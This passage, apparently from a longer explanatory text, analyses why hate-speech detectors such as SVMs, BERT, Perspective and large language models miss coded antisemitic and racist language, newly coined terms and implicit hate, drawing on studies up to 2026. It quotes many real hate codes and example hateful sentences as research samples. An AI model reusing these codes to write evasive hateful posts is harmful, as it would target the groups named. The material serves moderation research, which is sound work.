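The percentages refer only to active users. Israeli and Tsur excluded users who had fewer than five posts or had joined in the last 60 days, which removed 87.1% of the accounts in the Parler archive and 63.4% in the Gab archive. Hate mongers make up about 2% of all accounts on Parler and a little under 4% on Gab.

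## Coded language

Coded language means words or symbols that look harmless to outsiders but carry a hateful meaning for insiders. Israeli and Tsur did not count how many of the posts that detectors missed were coded, but other researchers have tested detectors on coded posts directly. Detectors miss much coded language because they score a word according to how people used it in the training data. It is less certain that codes explain why detectors perform poorly on alternative platforms, since much of the evidence comes from Twitter, Reddit and speeches in the US Congress.

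### Codes, slurs, misspellings and jargon

Most readers recognise a slur as hostile, but coded language works only if many readers miss its hidden meaning. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) examines the best-known kind, the dog whistle, which has one meaning for the general public and a second, often hateful, meaning for a smaller group. Most people take "cosmopolitan" to mean worldly, but some antisemites use it to mean Jewish, so a politician who attacks "the cosmopolitan elite" can deny having mentioned Jews. Some dog whistles are harmless, such as "wonder-working power", which a speaker can use to signal to evangelical Christians that he or she is one of them.

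A misspelled slur keeps its meaning, so anyone who recognises the word understands the post, and software can sometimes restore the original spelling. Coded language gives a new meaning to a normally spelled word, so software has no misspelling to correct.

Extremist forums also use plenty of jargon that is not hateful. Users of the Incels forum write "looksmaxx" to mean improving one's appearance, and a post advising readers to looksmaxx by exercising is not hateful. Linguists call such words in-group terms because using them marks the speaker as a member of a community, whether or not the words are hateful. A detector that treated every unfamiliar word as suspicious would flag the exercise advice but miss well-chosen code words, which don't look odd to outsiders.

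### Two codes from 2016

In autumn 2016 some Twitter users began replacing the names of ethnic and religious groups with the names of internet companies. According to BuzzFeed News' *Racist Social Media Users Have A New Code To Avoid Censorship*, the idea seems to have come from 4chan, where users were reacting to Jigsaw's plans for software against online abuse. They used "Google" as an insult for Black people so that Google would have to filter out its own name. Perspective grew out of the same Jigsaw project.

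The "echo", the triple parentheses that mark someone as Jewish, began as a sound effect on an antisemitic podcast in 2014, and people then put it into writing. The American campaign group ADL (2016) added it to its database of online hate symbols that June. CBS News noted that the echo was hard to search for because most search engines ignore punctuation. Twitter could not easily remove it either, because there is "nothing obviously offensive about parentheses" (Quartz, *Alt-right trolls are using these code words for racial slurs online*).

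An SVM misses these codes because it weighs each word separately. Suppose one trained on tweets written before September 2016 scores the post "gas the skypes", in which "skypes" stands for Jews. In those tweets, "skype" meant video calls and almost never appeared in hateful posts, so its weight would be near zero or slightly below it, say −0.2. "Gas" would mostly have appeared in complaints about fuel prices and might get +0.1. With the constant of −1.0 from the earlier example, the post scores 0.1 − 0.2 − 1.0 = −1.1 and is not flagged. The SVM cannot represent that the two words together refer to the Holocaust. It misses the echo too, because programs that count words usually delete punctuation first, so a name in triple parentheses becomes just the name.

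BERT has a better chance of catching these codes because it keeps the parentheses and takes context into account, so it might treat a plural noun after "gas the" more like a group of people than a piece of software. But in its pretraining text, writers used parentheses for asides and "Skype" to mean the calling software. Unless the labelled posts used for fine-tuning include the codes, BERT won't learn to connect them with hate and has to rely on the rest of the post. If the rest is mild, BERT probably won't flag the post.

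Perspective's definition of toxicity creates a further difficulty. Its score estimates how likely a reader is to perceive a comment as toxic, and it was trained on labels from ordinary readers. Readers who don't know a code perceive nothing wrong, so a low score for a coded post can be correct by Perspective's definition. In *How toxic is antisemitism?*, Mihaljević and Steffen (2023) found a comment in the published training data whose author wrote of "occultist blood suckers" and claimed that Zionists wanted a third world war. The 54 crowd workers who rated the comment gave it an average toxicity of only 0.33.

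### An SVM trained on the code

Detectors improve if people label examples of the code. Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, collected about a quarter of a million English tweets from autumn 2016 that contained a company name or another known code word. They labelled 1,999 by hand, 1,048 as hateful and 951 as benign. They counted a tweet as hateful only if its writer used the code word to refer to a community and was attacking that community. They therefore labelled as benign a tweet in which someone who understood the code warned a racist that his account would not last.

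The classifier was a linear SVM trained on which common words each tweet contained. It was tested with ten-fold cross-validation, in which the SVM trains on nine tenths of the tweets and classifies the remaining tenth, repeating with a different tenth each time until it has classified every tweet once.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets (1,048) | 873 | 175 |
| Benign tweets (951) | 236 | 715 |

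The SVM classified 79.4% of the tweets correctly, with 83% recall and 79% precision, but it wrongly flagged a quarter of the benign tweets as hateful. Every tweet contained a code word, so the SVM had to rely mostly on the surrounding text to separate hateful tweets from benign ones. The terms most closely correlated with hateful tweets were #MAGA (0.149) and #ALTRIGHT (0.140), followed by "gas", the echo and "white" (0.136 each).

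These correlations are weak. Even #MAGA accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the labels (0.149² ≈ 0.022). It is also a campaign slogan, so the classifier would probably have given a higher hate score to a Trump supporter who used it while complaining about a dropped Skype call. Magu and colleagues also say they removed punctuation before training. If they did this to the echo as well, they lost one of their best clues. The hashtags come from one election campaign, so an SVM that depended on them would probably have done worse a year later.

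### Perspective on German Telegram and Twitter posts

Mihaljević and Steffen tested Perspective on 3,642 German posts from the Covid-19 pandemic. About 3,200 came from Telegram channels that spread conspiracy theories or opposed the pandemic rules. About 400 were tweets about the German protest movement against those rules, which the researchers found using keywords related to antisemitism. A team of nine researchers labelled the posts. Most posts had only one annotator, but agreement on a further 445 posts was strong (kappa = 0.84).

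The team found antisemitism, or discussion of it, in 679 posts, and sorted these into three forms. Explicit antisemitism (29%) attacks Jews openly. Encoded antisemitism (41%) uses old stereotypes against supposed elites without mentioning Jews. Post-Holocaust antisemitism (29%) exploits the victims of the Holocaust, for instance by comparing vaccination rules with Nazi persecution.

Perspective generally gave higher scores to antisemitic posts. Its "identity attack" score, which covers hateful comments about someone's identity, had a median of 0.70 for the 679 antisemitic posts and 0.33 for the others. But the median varied widely with the form of antisemitism, from 0.83 for explicit posts to 0.63 for post-Holocaust posts and 0.53 for encoded ones. Mihaljević and Steffen concluded that a threshold of 0.5 would miss more than half of the encoded and post-Holocaust posts and around a third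 of the explicit ones.

That conclusion depends on which of Perspective's scores a moderator uses. It cannot hold for identity attack, since a median of 0.53 means at least half of the encoded posts scored above 0.5. Of all 679 posts, 72% scored above 0.5 on identity attack, but only 49% on toxicity and 40% on severe toxicity, which is meant for the worst comments. Researchers often use the toxicity scores to find hate speech. On this evidence they would do better with identity attack, although its higher scores probably bring more false alarms.

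Perspective did worse on stance. It scored posts that criticised antisemitism higher than posts that endorsed it on every attribute except threat. "The Holocaust did not happen" scored 0.13 for toxicity, while a sentence calling the Holocaust unique in its contempt for humanity scored 0.79. The denial is plainly worded and contains no insult or threat, whereas the condemnation contains the kind of words people use when they are angry.

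The pair of sentences is persuasive, but the comparison over the whole dataset is less so. According to Mihaljević and Steffen's percentages, more than nine in ten of the critical posts were tweets, while most of the posts endorsing antisemitism came from Telegram. The two groups differ in platform, topic and collection method as well as stance, and any of these differences could have raised the critical posts' scores.

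Readers may also disagree about whether all the encoded posts are antisemitic. Mihaljević and Steffen include stories that blame Bill Gates or the drug companies for the pandemic. They accept that people can use antisemitic codes without realising it, and they do not treat a single code as enough to make a post antisemitic. Some readers would still see a post blaming Gates as only a conspiracy theory about a rich man, and would consider a low score correct.

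Two studies, one by Mihaljević and Steffen and the other by Mendelsohn and colleagues, found that Perspective tends to give a hateful sentence a lower score when a code replaces a group's name.

### Dog whistles and language models

A large language model might do better because its training text covers much of the internet, including articles that explain codes. Mendelsohn and colleagues tested this with a glossary of 340 English dog whistles, mostly American, which they had compiled from academic papers, news reports and public wikis. They asked a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 what each term meant, using 480 written forms of the terms and 12 wordings of the question. Mendelsohn checked all 5,760 answers by hand.

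Some wordings explained what a dog whistle is, and some hinted at a hidden meaning with the word "secretly". The table gives the share of answers that contained the coded meaning.

| | Without "secretly" | With "secretly" |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of a dog whistle | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| Definition included | 43.7% | 54.3% |

GPT-3 produced the coded meaning of four in five terms at least once in twelve attempts, so the information was usually in the model, but whether it appeared depended on the hints. A detector scanning ordinary posts gets no hint that a word has a second meaning, so 8.5% is probably a better guide to that situation than 54.3%. The test also contained only real dog whistles, so it could not measure how often GPT-3 would invent a secret meaning for an innocent word when the question implied one.

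GPT-3 did much better on terms from politics and other offline settings (56.0% of answers correct) than on terms from the internet (29.4%). When Mendelsohn and colleagues asked it to list dog whistles, it produced 69.4% of the offline terms in the glossary but only 12.9% of the online ones. The echo was the only symbol it listed. Journalists and political scientists have written about "law and order" for decades, and Mendelsohn and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 may have memorised such explanations. If so, a language model will be weakest on codes that nobody has explained in public, which are the ones moderators most need help with.

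Recognising a coded term in a sentence is harder than defining it, because the same word can also be used innocently. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024), Kruk, Marchini and colleagues built a test of 100 sentences. Half contained a dog whistle, a quarter contained a dog-whistle term in its ordinary sense, and the rest contained no such term. GPT-4 was right about whether a sentence contained a dog whistle 85% of the time, compared with 66.8% for 62 crowd workers. Google's Gemini reached 86.7% after seeing a few examples.

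The models scored lower when they had to name and define the dog whistle in a sentence than when they only had to say whether the sentence contained one. Gemini did best, getting 73.5% of the definitions right. The models often said correctly that a sentence contained a dog whistle but picked out some other provocative phrase. Part of their success at detection must therefore have come from the hostile tone of the sentences, which would not help with a post whose only hostile element is the dog whistle.

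Models detect coded language far better when they are told what the code means. Kruk and colleagues gave GPT-4 a term, its coded meaning and ten sentences containing it, and asked which sentences used it as a dog whistle. They repeated the question several times and kept only consistent answers. At its best, GPT-4 had a precision of 96.2% on the coded uses, though the repetition lowered its recall. In most sentences, context seems to be enough to distinguish the coded use of "skype" from the ordinary one, if the model has been told the coded meaning.

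### Stormfront and Incels

On Gab or Stormfront, users can write slurs openly, so they have little need to hide from moderators, but codes have other uses. VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025) describes comments on a TikTok video in which some users explained dog whistles to newcomers and showed how to use them correctly. These users were welcoming recruits more than hiding from anyone. In Germany, fear of prosecution might also keep people writing in code on a platform that removes very little. Encoded antisemitism made up about 49% of the antisemitism-related posts in Mihaljević and Steffen's Telegram sample and 23% in their Twitter sample, but the samples are too different for a fair comparison.

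*IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test on extremist forums. The team collected 19.4 million posts from Stormfront and Incels, up to November 2024, and used a statistical method to pick the 3,050 words that seemed most characteristic of each forum. Doctoral researchers in sociology who specialise in these groups then read examples of each word in use and judged whether seeing it somewhere neutral, such as Twitter, would make them more inclined to think the writer belonged to the community. Ordinary misspellings and general internet slang did not count.

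The experts accepted 1,401 words for Incels and 399 for Stormfront. The Incels total is high partly because the forum's users build new words from a few parts, such as "-cel" and "-maxx", and 570 of the 1,401 contain one of the seven most common parts. Only one expert judged each forum's full list, although in a trial of 50 words per forum the experts and one of the paper's authors agreed well (kappas of 0.76 and 0.79). The lexicon covers all kinds of in-group language, from slang about murder to gym advice, so it is not a list of hate terms.

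De Kock and colleagues then asked seven openly available language models whether each word was in-group language, without training them on the task (a zero-shot test). Meta's Llama 3.3 did best, with an F1 of 64.4% on Stormfront and 80.0% on Incels. Full instructions, including the name of the forum and examples of what to accept, raised its F1 by about ten points compared with a bare definition. Adding posts that contained the word made most models accept more words, which increased recall but lowered precision.

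The higher F1 on Incels is misleading as a measure of which forum was easier. A program that accepted every word would have an F1 of about 63% on Incels, where the experts accepted 46% of the words, and about 23% on Stormfront, where they accepted 13%. Llama 3.3 beat this baseline by 17 points on Incels and 41 points on Stormfront. De Kock and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the balance of the lists and partly to the repeated word parts. Without the 570 words that contain those parts, the best F1 on Incels fell to 71.0%.

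In a separate task, Llama 3.3 defined words that the experts had already accepted, and the experts graded 2,400 of its definitions. With only a general explanation of in-group language, it defined 44.7% of the Incels terms correctly. With the name of the forum and ten posts containing the word, it defined 90.3% correctly. For Stormfront terms, it defined 73.5% correctly with ten posts, hardly more than with one. De Kock and colleagues think this is because Stormfront's users favour acronyms and symbols, whose meaning a reader can't work out from the surrounding sentence. Ten posts can also be misleading, as with one word that is also a transphobic meme, where all ten were about actual helicopters.

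In one Incels post, "going ER" meant killing women the way the mass murderer Elliot Rodger did, but Llama 3.3 explained it as extreme emotional distress or rage. It also took "roping" in that post, the forum's word for suicide, to mean forming romantic relationships. A detector that started from this translation would have missed the references to mass murder and suicide, although the words were neither rare nor misspelled.

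These tests helped the models more than real moderation would, because they supplied the forum each word came from and, for the definitions, the fact that it was in-group language. De Kock and colleagues somewhat improved a different kind of detector by training it further on the forums' posts, but the ten example posts are the easier remedy because a moderator could supply them without training anything.

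### Newer models

More recent models still interpret coded terms literally. *ToxiFrench* (2025) gives the example of a post from a French forum where users name a European nationality when they mean people of North African or Middle Eastern origin. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini explained the post as a comparison of prices. A French annotator unfamiliar with the code would probably have made the same mistake, and the wrong label would then have gone into training data.

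Adding explanations to the prompt still helps. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o failed to recognise a report of an antisemitic incident until the prompt defined the types of antisemitism. Definitions helped most with incidents involving antisemitic rhetoric, and worked examples helped more with physical acts such as assault.

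*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of 2026. It sorts codes into 11 mechanisms according to how the writer hides the meaning and how the reader recovers it, whatever the subject. These include substituting a similar-sounding word, using emoji, and giving an ordinary word or sign a new meaning by convention. Two annotators labeled 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, 44.8% of which contained a code. The study then tested whether three language models could find the coded posts, with and without a description of the mechanisms.

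| | Accuracy without the taxonomy | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 83.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% | 82.8% |
| SVM | 68.4% | – |
| Logistic regression | 68.1% | – |

The SVM and logistic regression, a similar method that adds up weighted words, had to classify posts collected with different keywords from those used for their training data. This is close to the real problem of detecting a code that is missing from the training data. A program that never found a code would have classified 55% of the posts correctly, so the older methods had learned only a little.

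With the taxonomy, GPT-5.4's recall for individual coded expressions rose from 48.3% to 62.3%, but its precision fell from 79.1% to 70.7%. Of the 11 mechanisms, recall was lowest for giving an ordinary word or sign a new meaning, as with "skypes". GPT-5.4 found 71.1% of the posts that used this mechanism, up from 56.2% without the taxonomy. The same prompts worked less well on 800 Chinese reviews, where GPT-5.4 was right 70.0% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 80.7%. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), a separate test on Chinese online reviews, found that no model was best on every measure. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest F1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most codes but raised more false alarms.

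Most coded language has little to do with hatred. Many TikTok users disguise words about sex, drugs or self-harm because they think the platform will hide their videos, and a restaurant customer may write a bad review in code. Firoozfar and colleagues stress that a moderator can learn from the disguising mechanism how a writer hid something, but not whether it was harmful. They recommend their method for a first screening, before a person or another model judges the content, and advise against removing posts on its results alone.

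### The cost of flagging code words

A list of known codes would also flag harmless posts, because most codes have an ordinary meaning that people use far more often. The glossary of Mendelsohn and colleagues includes "bankers" and "Federal Reserve" because antisemites use them as codes, but most people who mention either are writing about finance. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, collected 19 words, including "snowflake", that acquired a hateful or derogatory meaning and kept their old one. Together, these words have 73 neutral senses and 44 derogatory or hateful ones.

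Kruk and colleagues searched Congressional records and 45 controversial Reddit communities for terms in the glossary and found about seven million matches. They ran GPT-4 on 100,000 of these, and it identified 16,550, about one in six, as coded with high confidence. The true share is probably higher, because they discarded every doubtful answer. But even if it were twice as high, about two-thirds of the matches would be false alarms for a filter that flagged them all.

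Filters for coded language can also flag people who are not spreading hate. In June 2016, according to JTA, a Jewish news agency, Jewish Twitter users put the echo, a set of triple parentheses, around their own names in solidarity with people neo-Nazis had singled out. A filter for the symbol would have flagged them along with their harassers. ADL therefore warns in *Echo*, its database entry on the symbol, that users must judge every symbol in context. When Kruk and colleagues checked 400 of GPT-4's coded examples by hand, most of the real errors were sentences that referred to a code or criticised it, such as one from a 2001 speech in which a congresswoman warned of growing fears of a war against Islam. Mendelsohn and colleagues add that people under authoritarian governments and members of persecuted minorities use codes for their own safety, and software that detects hateful codes could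 also detect theirs.

Precision also varies from one site to another because it depends on how common the coded use is. If one use of "skype" in a hundred is coded, 10,000 tweets containing the word include 100 coded uses, and Magu and colleagues' SVM would flag 83 of them along with about 2,460 innocent uses, a precision of 3%. On a board where half the uses are coded, the same SVM would have a precision of about 77%. A moderator on /pol/ could therefore reasonably flag a word that a moderator on Twitter would have to let pass unless the rest of the post or the account's history also suggested a coded meaning.

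## New words and new meanings

A coded term hides its hateful meaning from outsiders, whereas a new term is one that came into use after a detector's developers had collected their training posts. Many terms are one without being the other. For generations, antisemites have used "cosmopolitan" as a code word, and any glossary of antisemitism explains it. "Holocough", a blend of "Holocaust" and "cough" from the Covid-19 pandemic, was new in 2020, but most readers would have recognized it as hostile. According to ADL, the phrase "Jew daycare" gained traction in 2025 among people who claim that feminism is a Jewish invention for drawing women into pointless jobs and away from having children. The phrase names its target and is new only as a combination of two old words.

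An old word can also take on a new meaning, as "skype" did in 2016. This is often harder for a detector than a new word, because the detector already has a weight for the old word and that weight is wrong.

### Words missing from the training data

A new word has no effect on a term list until somebody adds it, or on an SVM until somebody retrains the model, as with "parasites" in the earlier example.

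Developers can reduce the problem of unfamiliar words by counting short runs of letters as well as, or instead of, whole words. "Parasitic" shares the run "paras" with "parasites", so a detector trained on one would have some evidence about the other. *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification* (van Aken et al., 2018) compared the two approaches using logistic regression. Counting runs of letters gave an F1 of 0.776 on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, against 0.747 for words, and 0.764 on tweets, against 0.746 for words. The gain is small, probably because most unfamiliar words don't resemble any useful word in the training posts.

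BERT never ignores a word completely. It has a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 entries, which include common words and fragments of words, and it splits anything else into pieces. The program takes the longest entry that matches the beginning of the word, then the longest that matches the beginning of what remains, and continues to the end. Suppose someone on a cooking forum coins "soupmaxxer" for a person devoted to perfecting soup, and the vocabulary has "soup", "max", "x" and "er" but no longer entries that fit:

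| Still to match | Longest entry | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| soupmaxxer | soup | maxxer |
| maxxer | max | xer |
| xer | x | er |
| er | er | nothing |

BERT then represents each piece based on the other pieces and the rest of the sentence. "Soup" links the word to food, and the other three pieces add very little. In a sentence such as "my uncle is a soupmaxxer, he owns nine ladles", the context confirms the link to food, so BERT would probably classify the sentence as harmless.

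The same procedure works for a hateful coinage if one of the pieces is a slur, but it works badly for blends. Splitting "Holocough" into "holo", "co" and "ugh" would preserve neither of the two words a reader recognises in it. Pieces can also mislead BERT about harmless words. *ToxCCIn* (2021) gives the example of "magnificient", a misspelling of "magnificent". The model split off the final "nt" and gave that piece a toxicity score of 0.979, probably because "nt" is common in words like "ignorant" and "arrogant".

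A large language model also splits words into pieces. Its training text includes discussions of slang but ends at a cut-off date. For a word coined later, the model has only the pieces, the surrounding sentence and whatever the user puts in the prompt. It may not learn the meaning of a word coined in the last months before the cut-off either, because too few pages may use it. Example posts can supply much of the missing information, as they did for Llama 3.3 with the Incels forum's jargon.

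### How often unfamiliar words accompany misses

Van Aken and colleagues found rare or unknown words in 30% of the toxic Wikipedia comments and 43% of the hateful tweets that their system missed. These are the most quoted figures, and Yin and Zubiaga repeat them in their survey. The system combined several classifiers, all older than BERT. Van Aken and colleagues read 200 of the 1,794 missed Wikipedia comments and all 55 missed tweets, so the 43% is about 24 tweets.

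The percentages show how often unfamiliar words occurred in missed posts, not how often they caused the miss. Van Aken and colleagues put a post in every category that applied, and they did not count rare words in the hateful posts that the system caught. If 40% of those also contained slang or odd spellings, the figure for tweets would not be evidence that such words cause misses. They say the figure partly reflects how people write on Twitter. Their category also covers misspellings, abbreviations and ordinary slang, along with new words.

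Rare words were much more common in the system's misses than in its false alarms, where they appeared in only 8% of the wrongly flagged Wikipedia comments and 17% of the wrongly flagged tweets. One would expect this if a detector ignores unknown words and passes posts by default.

The test may even understate the problem for tweets, which were collected by searching for terms in HateBase. A hateful tweet whose only hateful word was too new for HateBase had little chance of being included. Yin and Zubiaga also cite another study from 2018 that named rare words and implicit expressions as the two main causes of missed hate speech. They doubt that splitting words into pieces is a full solution, because the original BERT was pretrained only on standard English.

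### Losing accuracy over time

If hateful vocabulary keeps changing, a detector should get worse as its training posts age, even on the platform they came from. *Time of Your Hate* (Florio, Basile and colleagues, 2020) tested this on Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma, because Contro l'odio, a public service that maps hatred of these groups in Italy, was running an SVM trained on data from 2017.

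One study trained an SVM and AlBERTo, a version of BERT pretrained on Italian tweets, on about 11,000 labelled tweets from 2015 to 2017. It tested both on about 2,000 tweets from each month between September 2018 and February 2019. Over those six months, F1 fell sharply, by 0.227 for AlBERTo and 0.284 for the SVM. AlBERTo's better use of context gave it no significant advantage over the SVM.

New hateful words don't explain the drop very well, however. Words that a detector cannot recognise should lower its recall, but recall tended to rise over the period, and precision fell. Precision must have fallen partly because the share of hateful tweets in the samples also declined. Florio and colleagues suspect that the annotators applied their guidelines, which used examples from earlier years, less consistently to the later tweets. The test tweets were also longer, averaging 38 words compared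 with 24 for the training tweets, because Twitter's interface had cut the training tweets off at 140 characters but supplied the test tweets whole.

Florio and colleagues also looked at what had changed in the vocabulary, using a measure called the weirdness index:

weirdness of a word = (its share of all words in the new tweets) / (its share of all words in the old tweets)

A word that makes up one in 1,000 words in January's tweets and one in 50,000 in the training tweets has an index of 50. The words with the highest index in January 2019 were about Sea-Watch, a charity whose rescue ship the Italian government refused to let into its ports. In almost every month, the words with the highest index were about a different news story. The words most typical of hateful tweets also changed from month to month, and were often plain verbs for crimes, such as killing, robbing and raping. People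 were mostly writing about new events in ordinary Italian. A detector that had learned to associate certain subjects with hatred would raise more false alarms when more people discussed those subjects, which would fit the fall in precision.

When Florio and colleagues retrained the models on tweets from recent months instead, accuracy still declined, but by less. AlBERTo did best when trained on all the previous months. Adding the tweets from 2015 to 2017 improved the SVM but made AlBERTo worse. Florio and colleagues estimate that AlBERTo's training tweets should be at most six months older than the tweets it classifies, though their six-month test was too short to establish that limit precisely.

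Because all these tweets came from one platform, the study shows that age alone can cause much of the performance loss that researchers attribute to a change of platform. Age could also have contributed to the term list's sharp drop in performance on Parler.

### Searching for new terms

Retraining needs new labels, and annotators can only label a term correctly if they know what it means. Several researchers have therefore tried to find new terms automatically. *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media* (2017) started from communities of hateful Twitter users and linked unknown words to known hate words used in similar contexts. Yin and Zubiaga describe a 2018 method that looks for words that don't fit their context. It uses word vectors trained on news, in which "skype" is close to words about telephones, so the word stands out in a tweet hostile to an ethnic group.

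Kikkisetti, Mustafa and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to discover emerging coded antisemitic hate-speech in extremist social media*, applied the idea of similar contexts to alternative platforms. Their best version works as follows:

1. They chose 16 known antisemitic expressions, such as "New World Order" and "Cultural Marxism", and used a commercial search tool to collect 659 posts containing them from sites including Telegram, GETTR and Minds.
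2. A program lists every phrase of two or three words made up of nouns, adjectives and verbs. It scores each phrase by TF-IDF, which in its basic form is the number of times the phrase occurs in a post multiplied by log(number of posts / number of posts with the phrase). A phrase that occurs twice in a post and appears in 6 of the 659 posts scores 2 × ln(659/6) ≈ 9.4, while one that appears in 300 posts scores only about 1.6. The program drops phrases with below-average scores and keeps the 200 most frequent of the rest.
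3. It deletes duplicates, the original 16 expressions, and any phrase that contains an obvious word for Jews, since such a phrase is not coded. This leaves 94 phrases.
4. The researchers continue BERT's pretraining on 56,000 more posts that contain the same expressions, and enlarge its vocabulary from about 30,000 entries to 55,000 so that it splits fewer of the forums' words.
5. BERT turns each phrase, together with the words around it, into a list of numbers. The program measures how close this list is to those for 14 of the original expressions (two were too rare to use) and averages the 14 results. The measure, cosine similarity, is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.
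6. A phrase passes if its average is above the median for all the phrases. The program repeats the comparison with ten sizes of context, from one word on each side to ten, and labels the phrase antisemitic if it passes at least nine times.

Of the 94 phrases, 29 were antisemitic by the researchers' own check. The program had a precision of 63% and a recall of 83%, which implies that it flagged 38 phrases, 24 of them antisemitic, and missed 5. Its precision was about twice what flagging every phrase would give. Correct flags included "white genocide" and "Kazarian mafia", and mistakes included "New York City" and "big part". The researchers intend the output for human monitors, who could read 38 phrases in a few minutes, so the false alarms would waste little time.

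It is much less certain whether the program can find new terms. The researchers looked up each phrase in three glossaries. If it was missing, they searched Google for it, alone and with the word "antisemitism", and read the first page of results. Under this test, a code too recent for any web page to explain would count as a mistake. The phrases that passed as new include "FEMA camps", from a conspiracy theory that is decades old, and "central bank". Kikkisetti and colleagues accept that many of their finds are new only to the program.

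The program also ignores single words, because the researchers could not filter them well, so it could not have found "skypes". It would delete "Jew daycare" at the third step. Because each comparison uses the median as its cutoff, half of the phrases pass whatever the posts are about, even if none of the phrases is hateful. Since every post contains a known expression, the program would miss a new code if its users had stopped using the old ones.

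*Coded Term Discovery for Online Hate Speech Detection*, the version published later in 2024, adds an experiment to show that knowing the codes improves detection. The test set was 132 posts held out from the dataset, 95 of them antisemitic. A BERT model fine-tuned on whole posts had a precision of 90% and a recall of 83%. A second model, given only the known coded terms with a few words of context, had 73% and 97%, almost the same as the 72% and 100% that would result from flagging every post. The paper reports a precision of 92% and a recall of 100% for a combined system that flags any post flagged by either model.

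The combined figures cannot be right if the rule was as described. With 73% precision and 97% recall, the second model must have wrongly flagged about 34 of the 37 harmless posts. The combined system would also flag all of those, so its precision could be at most about 74%. Kruk and colleagues' test is therefore better evidence that knowing a term's coded meaning helps, since GPT-4 did very well once it had that meaning.

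Kikkisetti and one of the other researchers, Nathalie Japkowicz, returned to the problem with Patrick Wu and Suneela Maddineni in September 2026, in the first issue of Digital Hate Review. They argue that a detector trained on known slurs will always tend to miss new ones, because a community often replaces a term once moderators' software starts to flag it. They therefore present their tool as a way to find new vocabulary for researchers to judge, rather than as a better classifier. This seems the right use for the method, since it is wrong about a third of the phrases it picks out.

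### From 4chan to mainstream feeds

New terms spread beyond the platforms where people coin them. In August 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), an extremism research organisation, published Peter Benzoni's *Lexical laundering*, an analysis of antisemitic slang that began on 4chan. The title refers to the process by which fringe vocabulary enters mainstream discussion and keeps its original meaning for insiders. The further a word spreads, the more easily a user can deny that meaning. Benzoni follows four terms, two antisemitic and two neutral, through a large collection of posts from several platforms. He concludes that the process produces new terms, many of them harmless at first glance, faster than blocklists can catch them.

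Blue Square Alliance, an American campaign group against antisemitism, also traces many current terms to 4chan and similar communities, but places more emphasis on how mainstream users often adopt them with different meanings and connotations. Both accounts can be true of the same word if some people on X use it to insult Jews and many more use it because it sounds funny. As such a word becomes more popular on X, its presence in a post gives a detector weaker evidence of hatred.

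According to VOX-Pol's *Hate in Small Portions* (2026), a local politician from the German far-right party AfD shared a video on Instagram in February 2026 that asked whether "an Austrian painter" had been right that elites drink children's blood. A juice-box emoji accompanied the word "elite". The painter is Hitler, the claim about blood is a medieval accusation against Jews, and the emoji refers to Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews" in English. Although Instagram is a mainstream platform, a detector trained on its posts from a few years earlier might have had no examples of the emoji used this way.

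If words regularly move from 4chan to X and Instagram, the difference in vocabulary between fringe and mainstream platforms is partly a delay. A detector trained on this year's posts from X may recognise a term that only 4chan users knew two years ago, while one trained on tweets from 2018 will miss it on both sites. To measure the effect of the platform, researchers should therefore compare posts from the same months. Moderators on mainstream platforms could also watch fringe boards for words likely to reach them, and a tool like Kikkisetti and colleagues' would be most useful for this.

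How much warning this would give depends on how many terms spread to mainstream platforms and how long they take. Four examples chosen to illustrate the stages of spreading are not enough to estimate either. Researchers could track all 1,800 in-group words that de Kock and colleagues' experts identified on Stormfront and Incels, and count how many later appear on X.

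## Hate speech without hateful words

A post can attack a group without using a slur, a code word or any other hostile term. "Funny how the nice towns are always the ones they haven't moved to yet" uses everyday words in their everyday meanings, yet most readers would take it as an insult to whoever "they" are. Researchers call such posts implicit hate. Implicit hate can also rely on code words, but a complete glossary of them would not help a detector with this example. Detectors trained on open abuse do little better than chance on implicit hate, and models trained on implicit hate still miss about a quarter of it. Most of these tests used tweets, so the difficulty is not specific to alternative platforms.

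### The forms of implicit hate

*Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) defines implicit hate as coded or indirect language, such as sarcasm, metaphor or roundabout phrasing, that disparages a protected group or person or conveys harmful views about them. The table paraphrases one of the paper's examples for each of the six forms of implicit hate it distinguishes, and gives each form's share of the 4,153 implicitly hateful tweets that the researchers first sorted.

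| Form | Example, paraphrased | Share |
|---|---|---|
| White grievance | So Black lives matter and white lives don't? That's racism | 35% |
| Incitement | Germany was Hitler, and Germany will rise again | 28% |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | Could Black people in Chicago stop killing each other? | 25% |
| Inferiority | No accident that the best places to live are mostly white | 6% |
| Irony | How awful, Disney will have to hire Americans | 3% |
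| Threats and intimidation | End all non-white immigration | 1% |

Some of the names are broader than they sound. "Incitement" includes praise for hateful movements and boasts of white unity, even if the writer doesn't call for action. "Threats" include demands to take away rights. Irony, perhaps the form people think of first, is rare in these tweets.

Readers could reasonably disagree about several of the examples. Someone who objects to companies replacing staff with cheaper foreign workers might make the joke about Disney and mean only that. ElSherief and colleagues count it as hateful because it came from a hate group's circle, where "Americans" meant white people. A detector that receives only the text lacks that context.

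Many readers would call the demand to end non-white immigration explicit hate speech, because it singles out people by race and calls for discrimination against them.

The hardest case is a headline in the data that reports the conviction of three Muslims. The headline may be accurate, but on an account that reports only crimes by Muslims, it helps build a stereotype. The hatred is then in the selection of stories, so a moderator who judged posts one at a time would have to either remove a true sentence or leave it up.

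### The test on tweets from hate groups

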